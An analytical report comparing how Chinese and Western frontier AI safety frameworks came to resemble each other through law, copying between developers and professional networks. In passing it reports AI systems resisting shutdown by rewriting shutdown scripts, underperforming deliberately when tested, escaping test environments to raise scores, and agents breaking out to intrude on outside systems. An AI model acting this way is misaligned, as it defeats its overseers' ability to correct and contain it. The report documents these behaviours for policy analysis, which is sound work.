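State pressure explains little about where frontier safety frameworks came from, because the first companies to write them did so before any government required one. It explains more about why Western developers keep them, since the EU and California now legally require frameworks from the largest developers. It may also help explain why Chinese developers were slow to publish any. The Chinese government has issued guidance on much the same severe risks, but companies don't have to follow it.

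### What would count as state pressure?

The plainest form of state pressure is binding law, where an authority can punish a developer that doesn't comply. But officials can also make their wishes known without a law. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The industry alliance behind the Chinese safety commitments told organisations to watch agents for abnormal behaviour and be ready to shut them down.

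A developer may also depend on a state for things it needs. In China, a company must register its model and pass a security assessment before it opens many public services, and it may also depend on the state for money. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, points out that the Chinese government is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. A company that depends on such a government has reason to guess what officials want even where no rule exists.

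Dependence on American chips gives Chinese developers no reason to adopt American safety practice, because the US government does not make access to the chips conditional on it. The dependence has still affected Chinese ideas of safety. The Chinese government's latest list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off chips, software and tools.

If state pressure were the main cause of likeness, developers under the same authority should grow alike, and developers in different countries should do so only where their authorities want the same thing. The American companies only partly fit this pattern. Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same federal and state laws, but the Future of Life Institute gave them very different grades. Both did have a framework, however, which some of those laws now require.

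### What Western law requires

The table lists the main instruments on severe risks as of early December 2026, including the Chinese ones.

| Instrument | Binding? | On whom? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | Yes | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | No, but it offers a way to comply with the Act | Companies that sign it | July 2025 |
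| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large developers | January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Developers, service providers and users | September 2026 |
| China's emergency-response guidelines | No | Providers of generative AI services | September 2025 |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, new AI article | Yes, but it creates no new duty for developers | The state | Amended October 2025 |

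The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", which roughly means risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led work on the code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about five to fifteen companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

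The Code of Practice gives these companies a detailed way to meet the Act's duties. A company may decline to sign it, but then has to show by other means that it complies. Signatories must pay particular attention to four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down;
- sophisticated cyberattacks;
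- harmful manipulation of human behaviour.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories write a framework, implement it, keep it up to date and notify the EU's AI Office of it. They have to define tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached, so that a regulator gets some warning. The framework must set out who is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model. Signatories have to settle all this at least two weeks before they put the model on the market. If the model then causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, they have two days to report it.

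On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so a Chinese company that offers an advanced enough model there faces the same enforcement as OpenAI. This may have contributed to DeepSeek's new policy on systemic risk.

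California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take once a model passes a threshold. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

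New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally can't override such laws without an act of Congress. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

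The EU, California and New York therefore want much the same document from much the same companies, so here the theory does predict likeness across borders. Mistral, a French company, is an awkward case because it had published no full framework by June 2026. It may have a framework that outsiders haven't seen, since signatories of the code notify the AI Office, or its models may have been below the threshold for the duties. If neither is true, Mistral was among the developers least affected by the strictest regulator, despite being the closest to it.

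### What the Chinese government asks for

On 28 October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen its monitoring and assessment of risks. The social enterprise Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the article creates no new binding duties for developers.

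TC260, the standards committee, had published guidelines for AI emergencies the month before. They cover harmful content, leaked or corrupted data, and attacks on the model, and rank incidents on four levels of severity. The highest level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Companies are to set up response teams, run drills, monitor inputs and outputs in real time, and report significant incidents to regulators. The newsletter found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control, so a company could follow the guidelines fully without having a plan for a model that copies itself to another server.

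The committee addresses that possibility in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a government document about risks that is distinct from a developer's own frontier safety framework. The committee has issued a new version each September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the first version in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to carry out Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative.

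The framework covered loss of control from its first version, whose drafters could not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The second version added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models.

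TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes part of this scenario as current. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that improve themselves recursively, and that people should watch whether it outruns human foresight and control. The framework lists taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding capabilities and refusing users' instructions among the risks that come from models themselves. It cites industry reports that some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and that others deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores.

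Version 3.0 also has a new section on agents. An agent may hold more permissions than it needs, misread what the user wants, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with or act on a corrupted memory. The document also describes an agent that launches a cyberattack of its own accord while pursuing a legitimate task. A new appendix covers how to manage the risks of agents. The internet regulator had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour and to leave the final decision with the user.

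Governments may worry about the same risks because they see the same incidents, even if neither presses the other. The Straits Times' story reports that escaped OpenAI agents intruded on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2026. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. An official in either country who reads about these incidents has grounds to add such behaviour to a list of risks.

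The law scholar Wen Yuheng told China Daily, in the interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that companies don't have to follow version 3.0, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark and companies that adopt it will find it easier to win users' trust. DiMaggio and Powell would have recognised both reasons to comply, since the first comes from dependence on a regulator and the second from the wish to appear legitimate.

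It is unclear how hard regulators will push. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, one expert describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check them and regulators carry out spot checks. But an official from the internet regulator's technical centre concedes in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails. Regulators will find it hard to enforce safeguards they can't test, so companies could comply mainly on paper.

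Courts might give the guidance more force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software, so a victim must show more than harm to win. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A judge deciding whether a developer was at fault might well ask if it followed version 3.0, although this is an inference.

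Official signals about loss of control are also mixed. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-hosted discussion of the speech, identifies this as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether he meant the alignment problems that worry safety researchers. According to AI Safety in China, an earlier report from a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A Chinese developer that wanted to please the authorities could reasonably conclude that they cared about loss of control but cared more about other things, starting with content.

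The internet regulator seems content with this arrangement. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and that it keeps its influence by updating the framework every year. The binding rules also leave a large gap. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that the rules focus on companies that offer AI services and exempt research and open-sourcing models. Many leading Chinese developers release their best models by publishing the weights. The group itself suggested more caution with frontier models.

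### Which came first, the frameworks or the law?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 without any government order to do so. It had developed the framework with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, a month before California's SB 53 took effect. Most of the spread between firms therefore came before any American legal duty to publish one, and coercion in the plain sense can't explain how frameworks began.

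The European dates are harder to interpret. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so companies knew that duties were coming. The drafters of the code's safety chapter then spent nine months on it and took in developers' comments on drafts. Two months after the final code appeared, and in the same month that SB 53 became law, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was widening the range of risks its framework covered. The company appears to have been adjusting to new rules, but because developers had commented on the drafts for months, the ideas could have come from either the developers or the drafters.

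Law is a better explanation for why frameworks persist. In 2024 a company could have dropped its framework and faced little more than criticism, but a large developer subject to SB 53 can no longer do that. The law does much less to stop developers from weakening their frameworks. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. SB 53 requires a developer to follow whatever framework it has published, but lets it set its own thresholds. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no point at which anyone had to stop.

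This resembles what Lauren Edelman found among American employers, whose own response to a vague law became the accepted form of compliance. With AI the order is partly reversed, because developers had a response ready before the law existed. In both cases the organisations that had to comply did much to define compliance. If legislators write leading companies' existing practices into law, those companies will appear to be obeying the state, although much of the influence ran from the companies to the legislators.

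A defender of the coercive explanation can reply that the companies saw the law coming. Firms often adopt a measure early to head off a law, shape it or prepare for it, so the state can influence them well before a vote. Some evidence supports this. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about such policies for the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act when Anthropic published its policy. Governments also hosted the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish frameworks, so those promises were arguably made under some state pressure.

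Anticipation of regulation can explain almost any voluntary measure, because a law might always follow. The argument is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out false, for example that companies will act first where a law is most likely, or that they will scale back their measures when a law becomes less likely.

Chinese developers are a reasonable test of whether the prospect of law is enough to make companies publish frameworks early. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 indicated that AI laws were in preparation, and a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no frameworks by June 2026. They may have expected any Chinese law to concentrate on content, as the existing rules do. If so, anticipation still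 matters, but the kind of law companies expect matters more than how likely they think a law is.

Nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments, and some companies have not kept them. Four companies have joined the original sixteen, and the twenty now include three from China, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty had not published the framework they promised. The eight include all three Chinese companies, which leaves five of the other seventeen. The expectation of new rules probably influenced how companies revised their frameworks in 2025, when the rules were close and their contents were known. It is a weaker explanation for what Anthropic did in 2023.

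### Are the rules themselves becoming alike?

State pressure could still make Chinese and Western practice alike in future if the states' demands converged. Zhang and colleagues find "emerging global convergence" on frontier safety frameworks in regulation. They show that the EU's code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all rely on such frameworks, and that the severe risks in those texts match the ones in TC260's framework. They also show that a frontier safety framework's main parts would fit into the first two phases of China's emergency management system (prevention and preparedness, then monitoring and early warning).

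This finding is well supported for Western law, but for China it is closer to a proposal. Chinese rules already require assessments before launch and incident reports, but Zhang and colleagues describe preparation for catastrophes as underdeveloped and recommend that regulators make frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk compulsory. They would not need to recommend this if the convergence had already happened. They also write that jurisdictions are reaching similar conclusions independently. If so, the likeness among the rules comes more from a shared problem than from one state pressuring another.

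States may also care about looking legitimate. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Beijing should pass binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, partly because doing so would make its appeals for international cooperation more credible. China would be adopting a foreign practice to be taken seriously abroad, as Japan did in the nineteenth century.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the EU, the United States and China use the same words about safety and accountability while regulating different things. To show this, they built a network of terms from each government's policy texts of 2023 to 2025, and linked words that appeared within 15 words of each other. They scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information,

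NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x, y),

where p(x, y) is how often both words appear in the same stretch of text, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each appears at all. The score is 0 if two words occur together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they never occur apart.

In the EU's texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", at 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.383, and in the Chinese texts *anquan* was most closely tied to "stability", at 0.242. The most influential terms in the Chinese network concerned generated content and its labelling, while those in the European network concerned product certification. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of society's infrastructure.

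The broad contrast is believable, but the Chinese link to stability is the weakest of the three, and "testing" is only slightly lower at 0.226. The results also depend on which documents go into the network. The American texts include President Biden's rescinded executive order, and any collection that contained China's labelling rules would make labelling look central. Such word counts can show how officials write, but they are poor evidence of what a company has to do before a release.

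The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Zhang and colleagues study one instrument for a few extreme risks, while Guo and Zhang study AI policy as a whole. Governments could agree that a developer should plan for the risk that its model helps someone make nerve gas and still disagree about almost everything else in AI regulation. Coercion would then make developers alike only in a narrow range of safety practices, and so far only where the agreement has become binding law.

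Even a strong regulator may not account for all the likeness among the firms it supervises. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024) draws on interviews with nine practitioners, each from a different organisation in the British financial sector, about where their firms' management of AI risk had converged and where it differed. Banks and insurers already had mature systems for controlling the risks of their mathematical models, and they could extend these to AI while clear guidance on AI was still lacking. That this explains part of their likeness is an inference from their circumstances, and nine interviews can't show how large each cause was. But British finance is a favourable setting for the coercive explanation, because it is intensely regulated by one set of national authorities. Chinese and Western AI developers share far less public authority, so other causes probably account for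 more of their likeness.

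## How much comes from developers copying one another?

Copying probably explains much of how frontier safety frameworks spread among American developers. It also best explains why OpenAI so quickly matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It explains less about what companies did afterwards. OpenAI, for example, gave its evaluators much narrower access than it had promised. In China there were signs of copying in late 2026, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

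### Why copy a rival's safety policy?

Nobody can yet show which safety measures would prevent a catastrophe, and closer access to the evidence doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. In October 2026, staff of METR, the nonprofit that had helped Anthropic develop its framework, worked inside the company to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

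An executive who has to write a safety policy in these conditions will find it much easier to start from what a respected rival has published than to wait for the science, which could take years. A copied policy is also easier to defend, because after an accident the board and the press will ask whether the company did less than its competitors.

If developers copy one another for these reasons, a practice should start at one company and spread to the others one after another. Later documents should share the first one's structure and perhaps its wording, and companies should copy highly regarded developers more often than they copy others. However, the same evidence would appear if a company studied a rival's policy and adopted it because it was convincing.

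### The spread of frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the four other large American-owned developers had frameworks within seventeen months. The last column gives the versions that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025.

| Developer | Framework | First published | Version compared in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.2 (May 2025) |
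| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 1.1 (July 2025) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | August 2025 |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 took effect in April and May 2026, and version 3.4, which Anthropic lists as current, took effect on 8 July. A rival that copies the policy may therefore be copying a version Anthropic has already replaced.

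The frameworks share a structure in which reaching certain levels of capability triggers safeguards. Singhal (2026) compared them in *The Conscience Fallacy* and found that they track misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also share the concerns that the model itself might undermine human oversight and that it might pursue its own goals.

The companies' wording differs more. Anthropic named its tiers AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI classes capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". The companies also gave different people the power to stop a release. They seem to have adopted an existing idea and worked out the details themselves.

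The dates are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because three of the five fall in the month of a summit. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the February 2025 Paris summit, which was the deadline companies had accepted at Seoul. But the summits explain the timing of the policies better than their content. The governments at Seoul asked for thresholds tied to safeguards, probably because Anthropic and METR had already shown what such a policy looked like.

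Anthropic was also an unlikely company to copy in 2023 if developers copy whoever is most successful, because OpenAI had the most popular product and far more users. But Anthropic's standing came from its reputation for caution, and DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy those that seem legitimate as well as those that seem successful.

Developers can now copy a template instead of a rival's policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a ready-made policy for an imaginary company, with blanks to fill in, which METR placed in the public domain. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, with additions from California's SB 53 and a list of elements common to existing frameworks. A model reaches one sample threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that it does not consider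 the template state of the art or believe that the template reduces risk to an acceptable level. A company that only wanted to look responsible could still adopt most of it quickly. If two future frameworks share a paragraph, both companies may have taken it from METR rather than from each other.

### The race to the top

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its policy. It writes that risk governance should be "exportable", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match those practices. He also expects public analyses of risk to improve outside oversight.

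Amodei's most specific example is about hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is a believable account of how a practice moves between companies, but it is Amodei's own, and he doesn't name a practice or a company. The rival he describes wants the practice because it is losing recruits, so it isn't copying under uncertainty. Amodei himself refers to "market-like forces". A company that adopts a practice to attract staff mainly needs the part that candidates can see, so this kind of competition could improve written policies more than the work itself.

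Amodei adds that the strategy works better for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. This fits the prediction that companies copy leaders most. It is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to lead. He admits the tension, since being ahead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself, so he presumably doesn't expect voluntary copying to be enough.

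### Weaker commitments

Companies can copy weaker safety commitments as easily as stronger ones. The first Responsible Scaling Policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened global catastrophe. Under a broader exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger openly and press the American government to act.

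Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would publicly announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

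In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and by June OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs. Much of the weakening at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came before Anthropic's decision, since their clauses about competitors were at least ten months older. If either company copied Anthropic, it more likely copied Anthropic's 2024 clause, which came before both of theirs.

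Competition explains these clauses at least as well as copying does. A developer that holds back alone may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer, because a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway. Each company can work this out without reading anyone else's policy. Copying may still have made it easier to drop a promise, since a company attracts less criticism when the developer best known for caution has dropped it too. There is no direct evidence that this influenced anyone's decision.

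Some clauses that depend on what rivals do are also sensible. For example, METR's template, following the EU's code, drops the requirement for robust security once anyone can download a more capable model. A thief would then have little reason to steal the weaker model.

Anthropic replaced some of its promises with public goals that it can revise. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system for attacking its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The system had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic turned other measures into recommendations for the whole industry. For fairly autonomous models capable of subterfuge, Singhal notes, the policy recommends an industry standard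 under which developers make a strong argument that the models will not commit catastrophic sabotage.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic kept developing new models, and Amodei still considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable. But anyone who compared only the written pledges would have expected less restraint from Anthropic in late 2026 than it showed.

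### Embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one company matching another began in September 2026. Amodei published an essay asking every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Altman also used the phrase "employee-like" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

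The programmes started a month apart. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

A month is too short for OpenAI to have watched Anthropic's programme, learned from it and then designed its own. OpenAI had to settle the scope of each assessment, security on site, conversations with employees and rules for publication. Some of the preparation began before either company made its promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, mentions that Apollo had been taking steps towards embedded evaluation for a couple of months. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught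 problems like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators had made similar arguments for years, and the intrusion gave both companies a reason to take them seriously.

The government also played a part. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They pledged, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

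But Altman made that pledge seventeen days before the accord, so the accord is a poor explanation for it unless the White House was already pressing the companies in private. Most likely, OpenAI copied the promise and both companies then planned their programmes in parallel, with evaluators who were ready for the work. We can check this against Google, Meta and xAI, which signed the same accord. If the accord was the main cause, they should bring in evaluators on similar terms.

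OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise more closely than its practice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. At OpenAI, each organisation has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will begin with a single large training run, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

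Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it hopes to help establish them. If OpenAI is right about the standards, whichever programme other developers copy first will matter a lot.

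Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's November report, saying it could speed up other developers. Other companies can therefore copy the arrangement but can't see much of the reasoning it produced.

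Anthropic had also borrowed the idea. Amodei's essay cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no comparable authority, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies. Anthropic copied the visible part of bank supervision without the legal power that stops a bank from removing its supervisors. It had earlier modeled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories. Even a developer that others copy seems to look for a respected institution to imitate when it has to invent something.

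### Restricted releases in China

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026, three days after the news of Anthropic's pause. The company held back some of the model's hacking ability and delayed the release of its weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, reports that MiniMax will publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

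Three days is too short for MiniMax to have planned all this in response to the pause. If MiniMax copied anything, it was Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos earlier in the year. The resemblance is close, and MiniMax must have known about such a prominent release. But MiniMax also had its own reasons. M4's attack on the company's systems would make most managers cautious whatever their rivals were doing. MiniMax also says M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models, so it could hardly argue that someone else had already released an equally capable one. The delay might also bring in money, because customers have to buy access through MiniMax until the weights are public.

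Other Chinese companies took different steps against similar risks. Ma mentions reports of new restrictions at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a different method from restricting access. If these companies were all copying one American release, their methods would probably be more alike.

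DeepSeek's new policy is better evidence of borrowing, though perhaps not from a rival. Ma reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are almost exactly the four risks in the EU's code of practice, and METR's template has the same four. OpenAI's framework is a worse match because it stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. DeepSeek uses rivals' models to set its tiers, but its list of risks probably came from the European code or a document based on it.

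### Copying research without copying safety practice

Chinese researchers have followed American AI research for decades, and one study attributes this to mimetic isomorphism. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, examined about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. They compared the keywords of papers by purely Chinese teams with those of papers by purely American teams, using the Jaccard similarity,

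J = keywords that both groups used / all keywords that either group used.

J is 0 if the two groups share no keywords and 1 if they use exactly the same ones. For each year of American papers, the researchers looked for the year of Chinese papers with the most similar keywords. If American papers from 2005 looked most like Chinese papers from 2010, the lag was five years.

The lag averaged 5.6 years between 2000 and 2009. It fell from five years in 2010 to one year in 2015 and disappeared in 2018. Min and colleagues conclude that China caught up partly by imitation and may now be on an independent path. Other measures also converged, including how widely each country's researchers collaborated. Purely Chinese teams wrote more than 70% of the AI papers that had a Chinese author, so most of the growth did not come from joint work with foreigners.

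The last part of the trend is weaker than it looks because the data end in 2019. The researchers could compare American papers from 2018 only with Chinese papers from 2018 and 2019, so the largest lag they could find was one year. The earlier decline doesn't have this problem. But a lag shows only who worked on a topic first. Chinese researchers may have copied American ones because of their prestige, or because neural networks had started to work, which gave anyone a good reason to study them. Min and colleagues themselves find it difficult to say that China's government directly imitated American AI policy, even though its first policy devoted to AI came a year after the American one.

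The study measures countries' research topics, not companies' safety practice, and the first can catch up without the second. By the study's measure, Chinese research had caught up in 2018, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no published safety frameworks in June 2026.

Companies have less incentive to copy safety practices than research, because a better training method improves their own models, while a rule against releasing dangerous models delays releases and mostly benefits other people. Research is also easier to copy, since researchers publish papers and often code, while developers keep many of their safety tests and the reasoning behind their release decisions private. A safety framework that earns an American company respect from its employees and from lawmakers in California may do little for a company whose regulators in Beijing care more about other things.

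Some safety practices also don't suit the products that Chinese companies release. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and block an account that looks dangerous, which DeepSeek can't do once people have downloaded its weights. A developer that publishes its weights can copy American companies' pre-release tests, and it can wait for the results, as MiniMax says it will, but it can't copy most of what those companies do after a release.

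## How much do shared training and professional networks explain?

Chinese and Western safety researchers know much the same methods, in large part because of professional networks. The networks explain less about what developers do before a release. Many of the Chinese experts who know the methods best work in universities and state-backed institutes and can't make a company use those methods. By late 2026, though, staff from several Chinese developers were contributing to safety guidance alongside those experts, and Z.ai had released a model in stages, much as the guidance recommends.

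### Knowing a method and feeling bound by it

DiMaggio and Powell traced normative pressure to formal education and professional networks. AI researchers have both. They read the same papers, go to many of the same conferences and compare their models on the same benchmarks.

But researchers can learn from a shared literature how to run a test without coming to think it wrong to skip it. An accountant who approves books she hasn't checked has failed in a duty, and other accountants will say so. An engineer at Alibaba who reads a paper on removing a model's safeguards has only learned a technique. She is under normative pressure if she would be ashamed to release a model without first trying the attack on it, or if her peers at other companies would think less of her for doing so.

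Outsiders can't observe shame, but they can look for its effects. If a norm binds developers, staff should object when a company skips a test, and companies should sometimes accept a delay or expense that no regulator, customer or rival has demanded.

### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is the best evidence of how much knowledge the two sides share. It sets red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is getting close to one. Zhang and colleagues report that one red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Two of the matching tests come from American-led groups. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological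 weapon, and LAB-Bench covers practical laboratory research.

Evaluators assign a model to a zone by considering together the setting in which people will use it, the people or faults that might cause harm, and what the model can do. A developer can release a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend its development or release until the developer has reduced the risk.

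The website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. An accident might start with an operator's mistake that sets off failures across critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when institutions can't keep up with widespread use of AI. Zhang and colleagues see the framework as a move beyond content moderation.

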